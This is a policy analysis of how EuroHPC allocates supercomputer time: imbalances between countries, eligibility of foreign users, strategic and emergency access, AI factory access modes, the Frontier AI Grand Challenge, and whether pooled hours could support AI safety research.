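### Correcting an imbalance

Article 17(11) of the 2021 regulation requires the Governing Board to regularly monitor how much of the Union share goes to each Participating State and to each category of user. The Board can then move hours between categories of users or activities. It can also propose support measures that raise users' skills to give them a fair chance of access.

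For a country that wins very little time, the Council had in mind help with applying. It did not mention moving hours between countries. Its list of remedies is open-ended, so the Board might try to move them, but it would have to reconcile this with the regulation's guiding principle of fair and transparent peer review. The Board can clearly give more time to small companies, for example.

Judging by the figures for central and eastern Europe, this seems roughly the right approach. If the eleven countries had succeeded at the overall rate of 68%, they would have won about 18 awards from their 26 applications instead of ten. If they had applied as often per person as Italy, they would have submitted about 156 applications and, even at their own success rate of 38%, won about 60 awards. This second estimate is optimistic, because less experienced applicants might do worse and the supply of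 hours is fixed. Still, encouraging more people to apply would probably bring these countries more awards than improving their existing applications.

The national competence centres are the main form of support. EuroHPC JU's *EuroCC 3 and CASTIEL 3* (2026) describes a network of 36 centres that offer advice, training and help getting access to supercomputers. EuroHPC has now funded them for a third period. According to the Commission, most EU countries had no such contact point before EuroHPC, and a small company could not get this help in its own language.

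The centres are less suited to correcting an imbalance between countries' scientists. In its 2022 call for the centres, EuroHPC JU wanted most of their resources to go to small companies, industry and public services, and allowed support for academic institutions only "to a limited extent". Most Regular and Extreme Scale time, however, goes to academic researchers. The centres' main clients are therefore not the people whose applications would change the figures, such as a physicist in Warsaw who has never applied.

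When two proposals have the same score and there is time for only one, the Board could also consider favouring the one from the country that has won less computing time. This would move few hours between countries, but it would barely lower scientific quality.

### What the evaluations found

The Commission's evaluation is most positive about the machines. Between 2017 and 2024, the total power of the EU's listed supercomputers grew almost 16-fold, and Europe's share of the world total rose from 12% to 20.8%. US computing power grew even faster, from 2.4 times the EU's in 2017 to 2.7 times in 2024.

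The European Commission considered it too early to judge the scientific impact of most research projects that EuroHPC funds, and noted that EuroHPC still had to evaluate their publications. It praised the fact that researchers anywhere in Europe can use the machines. This access does little for countries whose researchers rarely apply, and the Commission gave no breakdown of hours by country.

The evaluation is also not fully independent. The Commission based much of its assessment on an external study, but it also represents the EU on EuroHPC's Governing Board. Its evidence that users think well of the competence centres comes from reports by CASTIEL, the project that coordinates the centres.

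Outside auditors have looked at other matters. The European Court of Auditors' concerns in EuroHPC's 2022 report were about employer contributions to staff pensions. EuroHPC expected these to cost it about €5.7 million over its lifetime.

PRACE measured its impact mainly through its own indicators. On average, 73% of its users said they also had national, European or international funding for their work. This suggests that other funders thought well of the projects, but it doesn't measure what the computing time produced.

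Comparing projects on the same machine would test merit against fair return directly. LUMI suits this comparison because about half of its time falls under each principle. The case for merit would be much stronger if the competitive projects produced clearly better research per node-hour than the fair-return projects, in the same fields and with awards of similar size. Otherwise, governments could ask for a larger guaranteed return without much harm to science.

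## Who may apply, for what purposes, and what can override the queue

Before reviewers compare proposals for the Union share, EuroHPC checks whether each applicant is eligible. Under Article 16 of the Council's 2021 regulation, the share is open to users "residing, established or located" in certain countries. Nationality doesn't matter, so an American physicist employed by the University of Bologna can apply, but an Italian physicist working in Boston can't. Article 16 sets no condition on ownership either, so a US company's Irish subsidiary counts as established in Ireland.

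The eligible countries are the EU member states and countries with an association agreement, under which a country outside the EU takes part in an EU funding programme and normally pays into it. Researchers in these countries can apply for computing time even if their country is not a member of EuroHPC. Membership gives a country a seat on the Governing Board and a way to help pay for machines and research grants. EuroHPC JU's advice to applicants blurs this distinction, because one answer gives the association rule and another says that organisations from Participating States, which are EuroHPC's member countries, are eligible. Countries outside the EU need an association agreement to become members, so researchers in every member country qualify, but some associated countries are not members.

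### Why the date of purchase matters

Countries associate separately to each of the EU's seven-year research programmes. Horizon 2020, the programme for 2014–2020, helped pay for several of EuroHPC's first machines. Under Article 16, machines bought under the 2018 regulation are open to users in the EU and in countries that were associated to Horizon 2020, presumably so that those who helped pay keep their access. For machines bought after 2020, users outside the EU must be in a country associated to Horizon Europe, the research programme for 2021–2027, or to the Digital Europe Programme, which funds digital infrastructure. A machine bought in early 2021 fits both descriptions, because the 2018 regulation remained in force until July of that year.

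EuroHPC seems to apply a more generous rule. Under its advice, users from countries associated to the current programmes may also use the older machines, with Horizon 2020 mentioned as an alternative "where applicable". The difference matters for Canada, which is associated to Horizon Europe but was never associated to Horizon 2020.

| Applicant in late 2026 | LUMI (older rule) | JUPITER (newer rule) |
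|---|---|---|
| British university | Eligible | Eligible |
| Swiss university | Eligible | Eligible |
| Canadian university | Eligible on EuroHPC's advice, but not on the wording of Article 16 | Eligible |
| US university applying alone | Only if the Governing Board agrees | Only if the Governing Board agrees |
| German university with a US partner | Eligible through the German university | Eligible through the German university |
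| International organisation | Clearly eligible only if the Governing Board agrees | Clearly eligible only if the Governing Board agrees |

### British and Swiss groups

A British group can use LUMI because the UK's withdrawal agreement with the EU keeps British organisations eligible under the EU's 2014–2020 programmes until those programmes close. The group can use JUPITER because of the UK's association to Horizon Europe, agreed in 2023.

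The UK joined EuroHPC on 13 May 2024. According to the UK government's *UK joins European super-computing scheme* (2024), membership let British researchers bid for grants from the part of EuroHPC that Horizon Europe funds, worth about £770 million from 2021 to 2027. The UK has to match any grants its researchers win. It cannot receive grants funded by Digital Europe because it doesn't pay into that programme. It does take part in EuroHPC's AI network. According to HLRS (2025), the Stuttgart centre that coordinates a German AI factory, the University of Edinburgh's computing centre leads one of the network's 13 antennas in partnership with that factory.

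Eligibility for grants depends more closely on what a country pays than eligibility for computing time does. The Council also chose Digital Europe to pay the EU's share of the purchase price of the newer machines. A British team can therefore apply for free time on JUPITER although the UK doesn't contribute to the programme meant to buy such machines. The UK pays into Horizon Europe, so it is hardly a free rider overall, but access depends less on payment than in a hosting consortium.

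The EU excluded Switzerland from research funding between 2021 and 2024 because it had broken off treaty negotiations, according to *Research programmes between the EU and Switzerland reactivated* (Sperlich, 2025). Swiss groups still had access to the older machines through Switzerland's earlier association to Horizon 2020. This probably explains how they won time with all eight of their applications up to November 2024, even though Switzerland was not a member.

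Switzerland signed a new agreement on 10 November 2025 that made it an associate of Horizon Europe and Digital Europe, retroactively from 1 January 2025, according to *Status update* (2025), a notice from SERI, the Swiss research ministry. JUPITER has therefore been open to Swiss groups for almost all the time it has been operating. Swiss groups still can't apply to some grant calls, including Digital Europe's calls on cybersecurity and semiconductors, but those exclusions don't affect machine time.

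EuroHPC JU's *Governing Board* now lists Switzerland among the members. Switzerland must have joined between June 2025, when Albania became the 36th Participating State (Western Balkans Info Hub's *Albania Joins the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking*), and 30 October 2026, when Canada became the 39th (EuroHPC JU's *Canada Becomes the 39th Participating State of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking* (2026)). Twelve of the 39 members are outside the EU.

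Canada's entry also shows that partial association with Horizon Europe is enough for access to EuroHPC. Canada joined only Pillar II, the part for large joint projects on shared problems, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Canada joins Horizon Europe programme*. Article 16 doesn't distinguish between full and partial association, so a laboratory in Toronto can apply for time on JUPITER.

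### American partners and international organisations

No such agreement covers a US university. Its easiest route is a joint project with a German university as the applicant. The Americans can help design the simulation and analyse the results. It is less clear whether they may also log in and run jobs, because Article 16 refers only to "users" and has no separate rule for a project's partners. The German university could also apply for part of Germany's half of JUPITER, which is allocated under German rules.

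The US university could also ask the Governing Board for access in its own name. In "duly justified cases", the Board may grant time to organisations in any country, taking the EU's interests into account. The regulation doesn't define a justified case. A request would probably be strongest if the university offered something the project could not get in Europe, such as a unique dataset. A foreign laboratory could use this route for exceptions, but could not plan a research programme around it.

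The same provision covers international organisations, such as the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which belongs to its member countries and has sites in Reading, Bologna and Bonn. The Council mentioned international organisations separately, which suggests that an office in an EU country may not be enough to avoid needing special permission, although ECMWF could argue that its Bologna site makes it "located" in Italy. ECMWF has used EuroHPC's machines through the exception for strategic projects.

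### How PRACE treated outsiders, and what reciprocity means

PRACE tied eligibility to contributions more directly than EuroHPC does, since only researchers in countries that had signed up to PRACE 2 could lead a project. A US university could join a German-led project, much as it can now. A team in Israel could not lead one because Israel had not signed up, but it can lead a EuroHPC project today. Swiss researchers were eligible under PRACE because Switzerland hosted a machine, regardless of its relations with the EU.

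EuroHPC is also supposed to consider what other countries offer Europeans. The Council wrote in the 2021 regulation's explanatory recitals that the access policy for international partners should be "mainly based on reciprocity". If EuroHPC gave Japanese groups 2 million GPU-hours, for example, Japan would offer European groups time of similar value. The two sides would then have to compare time on different machines, as PRACE members did when they swapped Tier-1 hours.

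Recitals guide how an EU law is read but are not binding on their own, and Article 16 contains no reciprocity test. A US group could still cite reciprocity in its favour, because the US Department of Energy has awarded computing time to European organisations.

Reciprocal agreements appear modest so far. EuroHPC and RIKEN, the Japanese research institute that runs the Fugaku supercomputer, signed a letter of intent through a joint project called HANAMI (EuroHPC JU's *News*). Such a letter normally states a wish to cooperate and gives nobody a right to computing hours. The EU and Canada discussed reciprocal access to Canadian research programmes in April 2026, according to ERA Portal Austria (2026). Access to research programmes is broader than access to machine time, and a European group could benefit from it without using a Canadian supercomputer.

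### What users may do with the time

In 2021 the Council of the European Union required the use of EuroHPC supercomputers to "focus on civilian applications", with some flexibility, for example for cybersecurity work with both civilian and military uses. In January 2026 it replaced the paragraph containing this requirement and left out the quoted words, without giving a reason. The machines are still primarily for publicly funded research and innovation, public services, and innovation by smaller companies. A defence laboratory with a public research grant now seems to have a better case for applying through an ordinary call, although the conditions of the grant or the call could still exclude military work.

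The price depends on who the user is and what the work is for.

| User and purpose | Price | Must share the results openly? |
|---|---|---|
| University or public body doing research | Free | Yes |
| Large company working on a project funded by Horizon Europe or Digital Europe | Free | Yes |
| Small or medium-sized company developing its own product | Free, where appropriate | No |
| Large company developing its own product | Market price | Unclear |

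The exception for small firms makes sense because a company with 30 employees might lose its only advantage by publishing a new battery design. It is also a subsidy, since a larger competitor must pay for the same hours. The Council justified it by citing the market failures that small companies face, such as difficulty financing research. Large companies can also get free time if their project has a Seal of Excellence, a label for good proposals that the EU could not afford to fund.

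The last row is unclear because the regulation contradicts itself. Article 17 exempts only small and medium-sized companies from the open science requirement, so a large carmaker would have to share knowledge from simulations it had paid for. The recitals apply the requirement only to users who get their computer time free. The recitals' version is more sensible, since few carmakers would pay a market price and then give the results to their competitors.

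The EU's half of LUMI is about 47 million GPU-hours a year, so the 20% limit on commercial sales comes to 9.4 million hours. If the market price were €2 an hour, selling all of them would bring in almost €19 million. The limit doesn't apply to the states' hours.

The limit has probably had little effect so far. According to EuroHPC's advice to applicants, parts of which date from 2024, access is "currently" free of charge. EuroHPC is also still trying to buy a machine mainly for industry. In November 2026 it published decisions to cancel the tender for one industrial-grade supercomputer and to launch another.

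### Time for strategic projects

Some projects get part of the Union share without competing in a call. The Council told the Governing Board to write special rules for projects that are strategic for the EU, and gave examples including the Human Brain Project and a programme to link data on more than a million human genomes.

The main example in use is Destination Earth, an EU project to build detailed digital replicas of the planet, which scientists use to study extreme weather and climate change. *Destination Earth moves into Phase Three* (2026), from Belgium's federal science office BELSPO, names ECMWF, the European Space Agency and the weather satellite operator EUMETSAT as the three organisations that deliver it.

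EuroHPC JU's *Decision of the Governing Board of the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking No 65/2024* (2024) sets out the procedure. The project sent its request for 2025 and 2026 to the Executive Director on 1 October 2024. The Director assessed its relevance and passed the conclusions to the European Commission, which agreed that the project was strategic. The Director then made a technical assessment, and the Board endorsed it on 27 November. The process took eight weeks, about half as long as a Regular application.

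Destination Earth received 5% of EuroHPC's time on each of five machines: JUPITER, LUMI, Leonardo, MareNostrum 5 and MeluXina. That was half of what EuroHPC sets aside for strategic projects, and the project may also use the other half until another project needs it. The 5% is about 4.7 million GPU-hours a year on JUPITER and about 2.35 million on LUMI, where a consortium member gets the same amount for €5 million. EuroHPC can reduce the allocation if the project doesn't use it. In October 2026 it published a further decision on the project's access for 2027 and 2028.

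ECMWF's *Harnessing EuroHPC to build digital twins of the Earth* says that only this strategic access makes the project possible. ECMWF has an interest in saying so because it benefits from the access, but the argument is reasonable. A team that produces climate simulations year after year needs a steady supply of computing hours, and it could not keep its staff and software ready if every allocation depended on a new competition.

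Nobody compares Destination Earth's scientific value with that of the proposals it displaces. The Commission decides whether a project is strategic, and Destination Earth is its own initiative. The Council had also named the project in the regulation, so the Commission was almost certain to call it strategic. The Board's approval gives the states some control, and two-year allocations force a regular review. EuroHPC could improve the process by asking its scientific experts to assess the project at each review, without making it compete for a place.

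These special uses could eventually take up 85% of the Union share if EuroHPC sold the full 20%, gave 10% to strategic projects and used the full 55% available for its AI modes, assuming that none of the categories overlap. The four general modes would then have 15%, or about 14 million GPU-hours a year on JUPITER. Actual use is probably far from these limits, but researchers who run ordinary simulations have some reason to watch them.

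### Emergencies, security and defence

The rule for emergencies is stronger, because the Executive Director "shall grant" direct access when the EU asks for it, under conditions the Governing Board has set in advance. The EU can ask on behalf of health, climate and other emergency services, for crisis management, or for cases it considers essential to its security and defence. Article 17 sets no limit on hours. Its title refers to the Union's access time, so the EU presumably cannot take hours from the host and its partners.

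This exception covered defence even when the regulation still required a civilian focus, because the Council wrote that requirement "without prejudice to" emergency and security access. The 2026 change therefore removed a restriction on ordinary use of machines that were already open to military work under the exception.

The COVID-19 pandemic is the best-known case of urgent computing in Europe, but it came before this rule. PRACE responded with its fast-track call, which sped up the process but still required researchers to apply and compete. Such a call is a good way to find ideas nobody in government has thought of, such as a new method of screening drugs, while direct access suits work that an authority already knows it needs. In 2021 the Council mentioned pandemic uses of both kinds, from identifying treatments to predicting the spread of the virus and planning the distribution of medical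 supplies.

A legal right to the machine doesn't make nodes available immediately. Suppose a flood agency needs 500 nodes within an hour and every node is busy with jobs that will run for another day. The centre can stop some of those jobs, which may lose their unsaved work, or it can keep 500 nodes free all year in case of an emergency. Stopping jobs usually wastes less computing time if programs save their progress regularly. A months-long project on COVID-19 drugs needs neither measure, because the centre can move it to the front of the queue.

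### Foreign companies in the AI gigafactories

Private consortia provide most of the money for AI gigafactories, and the Council's 2026 regulation requires the coordinator representing each consortium to have its headquarters in the EU and be controlled by people or organisations established there. A US company's Irish subsidiary therefore could not coordinate a gigafactory, even though it can apply for time on JUPITER.

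Other members of the consortium face looser conditions. Companies from Participating States can join, and the call can also admit companies from associated countries, and from elsewhere if they don't threaten the security and defence interests of the EU and its members. EuroHPC must restrict or exclude companies from non-member countries if their participation would harm the EU's strategic interests, autonomy or security.

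EuroHPC membership therefore matters more here than for ordinary computing time. A British or Swiss company starts in the same category as a French one, but it cannot be the coordinator or host the site in its own country. Canada entered that category three months after the competition for sites opened.

A country outside EuroHPC can improve its companies' position by signing an AI gigafactory Cooperation Agreement with EuroHPC. The agreement specifies whether companies controlled from that country may join a consortium and use the gigafactories. In principle, the restrictions then no longer apply to companies established in that country. The regulation names no countries, but the United States is the obvious candidate, since American companies design most of the leading AI chips. A consortium's suppliers must meet the same eligibility conditions as its members, so a strict ban on American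 companies would leave the gigafactories with few chips to buy.

The rules for using the EU's hours are closer to those for supercomputers. Users must be in an EU country or in one associated with Horizon Europe, Digital Europe or the Connecting Europe Facility, which funds networks. Public bodies use the hours for free, as do smaller companies developing their own products. The Governing Board must also reserve some capacity for EU-funded research projects and give them priority in the queue.

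Each gigafactory's consortium sells its own hours, but some of its decisions need approval from a public governance body made up of the Commission and the states that helped pay for the gigafactory. The consortium needs this approval before it signs an access agreement with a foreign organisation that "might raise concerns" about the EU's strategic interests, autonomy or security. It also needs approval to move critical assets out of the EU, make a major change in ownership or significantly change the site's strategic purpose.

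Suppose a consortium has 520 million GPU-hours a year to sell and an American AI company offers to buy 100 million of them. The consortium would have to judge whether the sale might raise concerns and, if so, wait for approval. The regulation sets no deadline for the public body's decision, so a customer that needs the hours next month may go elsewhere. This could make it harder to finance a site that depends on a few very large customers. The EU could reduce the uncertainty by publishing in advance the countries and kinds of work for which a consortium doesn't need approval.

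## AI projects on the shared machines

Until the gigafactories open, AI developers who want computing time from EuroHPC have to use the same supercomputers as everyone else. Training a language model is mostly low-precision arithmetic on GPUs, while many scientific simulations need high precision and fast access to memory. One machine can often do both, but the review procedure was harder to adapt. A competitor may release a better model while a start-up waits four months for a Regular decision.

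### From one AI mode to four

EuroHPC first provided for AI projects through a single call, which opened a mode for AI and data-intensive applications to companies, start-ups and public bodies (EuroHPC JU, 2024). The current arrangement, in place since April 2025, has three modes for industry and one for science.

| Mode | Who may apply | Award | Review | Cut-off dates | Promised time | Duration |
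|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Start-ups and small companies new to supercomputers | Probably 5,000 GPU-hours | Eligibility and technical check | None | 2 working days | 1–3 months |
| Fast Lane | Start-ups and small companies with some experience | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours | First come, first served | None | 4 working days | 1–3 months |
| Large Scale | Companies with large AI projects | Over 50,000 GPU-hours | Technical and peer review | Two a month | 10 working days | 3, 6 or 12 months |
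| AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects | Researchers, public bodies, and companies in EU-funded projects | 20,000–90,000 node-hours | Technical and peer review | Six in 2026 | 1 month | 6 months |

The cut-off schedule for the industrial modes comes from EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* on AI factories. The decision time for Large Scale comes from Granted AI, a website that lists funding opportunities. The range for AI for Science comes from the Czech overview *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025), which also lists a fixed 5,000 GPU-hours for a short industrial award. This is presumably the Playground amount, because Fast Lane goes up to 50,000.

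Suppose a start-up in Porto wants to adapt an open language model to read Portuguese contracts. Under the terms in EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories*, the start-up chooses one machine and briefly explains why its project is relevant. EuroHPC handles applications in order of arrival, without comparing them. If the start-up applies on a Monday, it could have access by Wednesday, with guidance from the AI factory that hosts the machine.

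With 5,000 GPU-hours, the company could train a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) on roughly 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words). This estimate assumes that each GPU sustains 125 trillion calculations a second and that training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token. That much training is plenty for a test on contracts, but far too little to build a good general model from scratch.

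The start-up could then move to EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*, which offers expert support and the larger award of 50,000 GPU-hours, enough to run about 23 GPUs continuously for three months. On the same assumptions, the company could train its model on about 540 billion tokens.

Anything bigger goes to Large Scale access, where reviewers do evaluate the proposal. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls* limits this access to one year. There are two cut-offs a month and decisions take ten working days, so a company that narrowly misses a cut-off waits only about a month for an answer. Companies that have won certain awards from the European Innovation Council, the EU's fund for young technology firms, skip the evaluation and get priority.

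According to LUMI's *Access calls for AI Factories*, the hours are free for small AI companies, while other industrial users can pay by use. But Granted AI points out that the award includes no money for staff or data. Employing five engineers at €80,000 a year each costs €100,000 over three months. A full Fast Lane award is worth about €21,000 at LUMI's cost, or €100,000 at a market price of €2 an hour. A start-up therefore needs investors or a grant to make much use of the free computing time.

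University groups and public bodies cannot use any of the industrial modes, so they apply through EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025), which is open to scientists whether or not they have other funding. On machines with four GPUs per node, its awards come to between 80,000 and 360,000 GPU-hours. The largest would keep about 82 GPUs running for the whole six-month allocation.

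EuroHPC's Extreme Scale call has no separate track for AI, so a university AI laboratory competes with physicists and climate scientists for the same hours and waits as long as they do. EuroHPC JU expects to announce the results of the October 2026 round at the end of March 2027, and projects can start on 1 April. A company can avoid this wait by using Large Scale, but a university that needs more than 90,000 node-hours has to choose between Regular and Extreme Scale.

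### What EuroHPC gave up for speed

EuroHPC gave up scientific review altogether in Playground, so a weak project that arrives on Monday gets its hours ahead of an excellent one that arrives on Tuesday. The loss is small, because 5,000 GPU-hours cost only about €2,100 on LUMI and a panel of experts could easily cost more. The argument is still fairly good for Fast Lane, although a company could use €21,000 worth of time on an idea a specialist would have rejected.

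Experts assess AI for Science proposals on the same three criteria as in Regular mode, but EuroHPC awards time to those that pass in order of arrival. Suppose a machine has 100,000 node-hours left and two teams each request 60,000. If both proposals pass, the team that applied first gets its hours, even if its proposal is decent and the other is outstanding. The second team has to wait or move to another machine. In a Regular call, the outstanding proposal would have ranked higher and received the hours.

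In return, researchers wait at most about three months for access, compared with nearly eleven in Regular mode. The 2026 cut-offs are six to nine weeks apart, and EuroHPC promises access within a month of each. A team that missed the 30 October cut-off can apply by 11 December and start by 11 January.

The difference in waiting time is hard to defend for projects of the same size. On LUMI's GPUs, a Regular project can be any size that AI for Science allows. A biologist who applies to train a model that predicts how proteins fold gets a decision in a month, while a colleague who asks for the same number of hours to simulate the folding directly waits four months.

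The faster procedure for AI projects gives applicants a reason to present their work as AI. The call covers research that relies on AI models "as part of their research workflow", and a simulation group could meet that condition by adding a small model to speed up one step. Reviewers can reject obvious cases, but many projects now do combine simulation with AI. EuroHPC could remove the incentive by using the faster procedure for all awards below 90,000 node-hours, but it would then have to allocate time for ordinary science on a first-come basis too.

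AI for Science awards also last only six months, half as long as Regular ones, so a group that spends two months preparing its data has four left for training. This probably matters less to industrial users with short product cycles than to doctoral students.

### Take-up

EuroHPC's descriptions of the four AI modes do not give the number of applications, awards or hours. The best available figures are from Guerreiro's count up to November 2024, when 25 of the 289 awards (about 9%) had come through the AI mode of the time. Those awards received roughly 1% of the node-hours. That mode had been open for less than a year, so these figures are weak evidence of demand today.

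Demand appears to have grown. EuroHPC JU now warns Playground applicants, as it does scientists, that parts of some machines may be unavailable because so many people want to use them. The promise of access in two days is less useful to a company if the machine its software needs has no hours left.

On LUMI, the 30% cap for industrial AI comes to about 14 million GPU-hours a year. That would cover 282 Fast Lane awards of the maximum size if the other two industrial modes used nothing. The 25% for science would cover about 33 of the largest AI for Science awards. Much of the demand fell on the older machines because many of the AI factories began work before they had new hardware. In January 2026, at least ten of the 19 were still waiting for it.

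Radium, a European start-up, uses the science mode to train medical imaging models on Leonardo. EuroHPC JU's *Big data, bigger compute, smarter radiology* presents Radium's work as a way to help radiologists work faster and detect diseases more accurately. A start-up is an unusual user of this mode, which admits companies only if they take part in an EU-funded research project.

The largest awards to AI companies have come through special competitions. Four start-ups won the Large AI Grand Challenge from 94 proposals, a success rate of 4%, far lower than in the ordinary calls. They shared €1 million and 8 million GPU-hours on LUMI and Leonardo, for use over 12 months, according to LUMI's *AI grand challenge winners*. If they divided the time equally, each received 2 million GPU-hours, forty times the Fast Lane maximum.

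LUMI expected the winners to release their models under an open-source licence for non-commercial use or to publish their findings. The choice affects how much others benefit from the public's investment. A published paper helps other researchers, but they would have to repeat the training to get the model.

### Free hours for open frontier models

The Council of the European Union gave such competitions an explicit legal basis in January 2026. Under the new Article 12b(11), EuroHPC may use the Union share at AI factories or gigafactories to give free time to European projects that develop open frontier models, the most capable models that developers release publicly. EuroHPC must choose the projects through an open EU-wide competition, and the winners must make their models widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses. EuroHPC does not have to hold such a competition,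 and the article sets no minimum number of hours.

Less than a month later, on 13 February, the European Commission launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge. EuroHPC JU (2026) offered the single winner up to 2.5% of its overall computing capacity for one year. The contest closely matches the purpose of Article 12b(11), but it may have had a different legal basis, because the article makes EuroHPC the organiser and the Commission ran the contest through AI-BOOST, an existing EU project.

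The conditions left few possible winners. The model needed at least 400 billion parameters, and Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* states that applicants had to be established and controlled in the EU. A private company had to lead the project, and applicants needed expertise in all the official EU languages and a record of developing models with more than 100 billion parameters. These requirements reduced the risk of giving millions of computing hours to a team that could not use them, but they also prevented universities from leading a project and excluded almost every start-up of the kind that had entered the earlier contest.

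Applications closed on 13 April, and 67 days later the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, as the winner (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). Its members include two institutes of Fraunhofer, the German applied research organisation (葉, *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘*, 2026). The consortium plans to release a model in 2027 with about 500 billion parameters, covering all 24 official EU languages.

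How much computing the prize provides depends on what "overall computing capacity" means. EuroHPC's fastest machines together reached about 1,990 petaflops in the June 2026 ranking. If EUROPA gets 2.5% of that, it has about 50 petaflops, or a twentieth of JUPITER. That is equivalent to 1,200 of JUPITER's chips, or about 9.5 million GPU-hours over the year. If EuroHPC meant 2.5% of the Union share, EUROPA would get half as much or less.

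Whether 9.5 million GPU-hours are enough depends on the model's design. The organisers encouraged a mixture of experts, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. Suppose EUROPA's model uses 50 billion of its 500 billion parameters for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens. If each chip sustains 350 trillion calculations a second, training takes about 3.6 million GPU-hours, leaving about 5.9 million for tests and failed runs. A model of the same size that used every parameter for every token would need about 36 million GPU-hours, almost four times the prize.

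The Commission's goal of a model at the forefront of global AI seems optimistic. In the 2026 regulation, the Council of the European Union expected even the most advanced AI factories to develop "mainly middle-range AI models". It estimated that the next generation of frontier models would need at least three to four times as many processors as the most powerful factory has. For a site of JUPITER's size, that means at least 72,000 to 96,000 chips, while EUROPA has the equivalent of 1,200 chips for a year.

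EUROPA could still produce a useful model, especially for languages that American and Chinese developers neglect. Domyn has at least shown that it can train on a EuroHPC machine. On 20 October it released Domyn Edge, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on Leonardo with 13 trillion tokens. At 125 trillion calculations a second per GPU, the training would have taken about 700,000 GPU-hours. Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, told reporters that Europe also needs more investment and has to persuade its companies to adopt European systems (葉). Free computing time helps only a little with investment and doesn't help persuade companies.

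### Safety research on EuroHPC machines

EuroHPC does not list safety as a criterion or a priority in its descriptions of the AI modes. The closest match is in AI for Science, which EuroHPC JU describes as focusing on "ethical Artificial Intelligence" alongside foundation models and generative AI. Ethical AI can include work on bias or privacy as easily as research on keeping a model under human control. The three grading criteria are general, so reviewers are not told to prefer a safety proposal to an equally good one on drug discovery. A safety proposal would still be eligible, because a university team studying interpretability, or how a model produces its answers, clearly relies on AI models in its research.

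In the 2026 regulation, the Council included "security and trustworthiness" among the criteria for choosing gigafactories, as part of the quality of service a site offers its users. It also told the Governing Board to write special access rules for security projects. Neither provision reserves computing hours for research on the safety of AI models.

EUROPA may have to do safety testing under the EU's AI Act, which the winner of the Grand Challenge must comply with. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then test the model, including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. The mixture-of-experts example above takes 4.5 × 10²⁴ calculations, less than half the threshold. If EUROPA spent all 9.5 million hours on training at the same speed,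 it would exceed the threshold, at about 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations.

None of the AI projects described here has safety as its main subject. One of the four start-ups in the earlier challenge analyses hate speech, which concerns harmful content written by people more than the behaviour of AI systems. But these projects are a few well-publicised winners out of more than 2,000, and a poor guide to the rest. A small study of a model's robustness, or how well it handles unusual or hostile inputs, could easily have received time without publicity. To find out, someone would have to read the summaries as well as the titles in EuroHPC's list of awarded projects, since engineers also use "robustness" for bridges and power grids.

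## Whether the model would work for AI safety research

EuroHPC reserves no hours for AI safety research. A group of states could create such a reserve by pooling some of their own machine time. Most proposals for sharing AI computing power are for something much larger.

### Proposals for shared computing

The best-known proposal is a "CERN for AI". CERN is the particle physics laboratory near Geneva whose member states share the cost of accelerators that none of them would build alone. *CERN for AI*, a 2024 report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposed that the EU spend €30–35 billion over three years on an institute for trustworthy AI, with one site for its researchers and up to five for its computers. They considered EuroHPC too small for this. Its eight supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips in total, while Microsoft reportedly planned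 to have 1.8 million by the end of 2024. JUPITER has since added about 24,000 to EuroHPC's total.

The think tank's second report, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), recommends the same legal form as EuroHPC, a joint undertaking, partly because EuroHPC began operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. The report also presents EuroHPC as a warning, because EuroHPC adopted restrictive hiring rules and had only 36 staff at the end of 2023. Safety would be one of the proposed institute's purposes, and at least a quarter of its spending on computing and staff would go to foundational research such as interpretability.

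*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo published at Oxford, proposes a partnership of countries that have strong AI sectors but cannot keep up with the United States and China on their own. It lists JUPITER, Alice Recoque and the planned gigafactories among the machines the partnership could use. Members could contribute money, computing, data or staff, and their access would depend on how much they gave. EuroHPC takes a similar approach, though the memo cites CERN as the precedent. The partnership would build frontier models, mainly so that members don't depend on foreign ones.

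*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) comes closest to a safety allocation. One option it describes is a "CERN for AI Safety", which would study how AI systems behave and how to control them. It cites EuroHPC only in a footnote, as an example of governments widening access to computing. Haydn Belfield, one of the co-authors, later developed a different version in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). He suggests a project led by the United States with its allies and private companies, which could complement or replace EuroHPC and similar national programmes. It would be modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, whose partner countries belong to one of three tiers, partly according to what they pay. Belfield rates this plan above a purely private or national project on legitimacy and safety, but last on feasibility.

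All of these proposals refer to EuroHPC, but none takes PRACE as its model or suggests that states keep their machines and pool some of the hours for safety research. The idea examined here therefore has no established advocate. Its practical advantage is that a pool of hours is much easier to specify than a new laboratory. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thinks the main obstacle to a CERN for AI is the lack of a detailed plan that fits national and corporate incentives (Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*).

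The case for a pool depends on five claims: that safety researchers outside the leading AI companies lack computing power, that states have suitable supercomputer hours to give, that states will give them if they keep a share, that peer review can pick good projects before the work goes out of date, and that foreign users can work on the machines without creating a serious security risk.

### How much computing outside researchers lack

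University researchers have little computing power compared with AI companies. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Four GPUs running all year deliver about 35,000 GPU-hours, while the smallest request the UK accepted in its 2026 open access call for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, was 50,000 GPU-hours.

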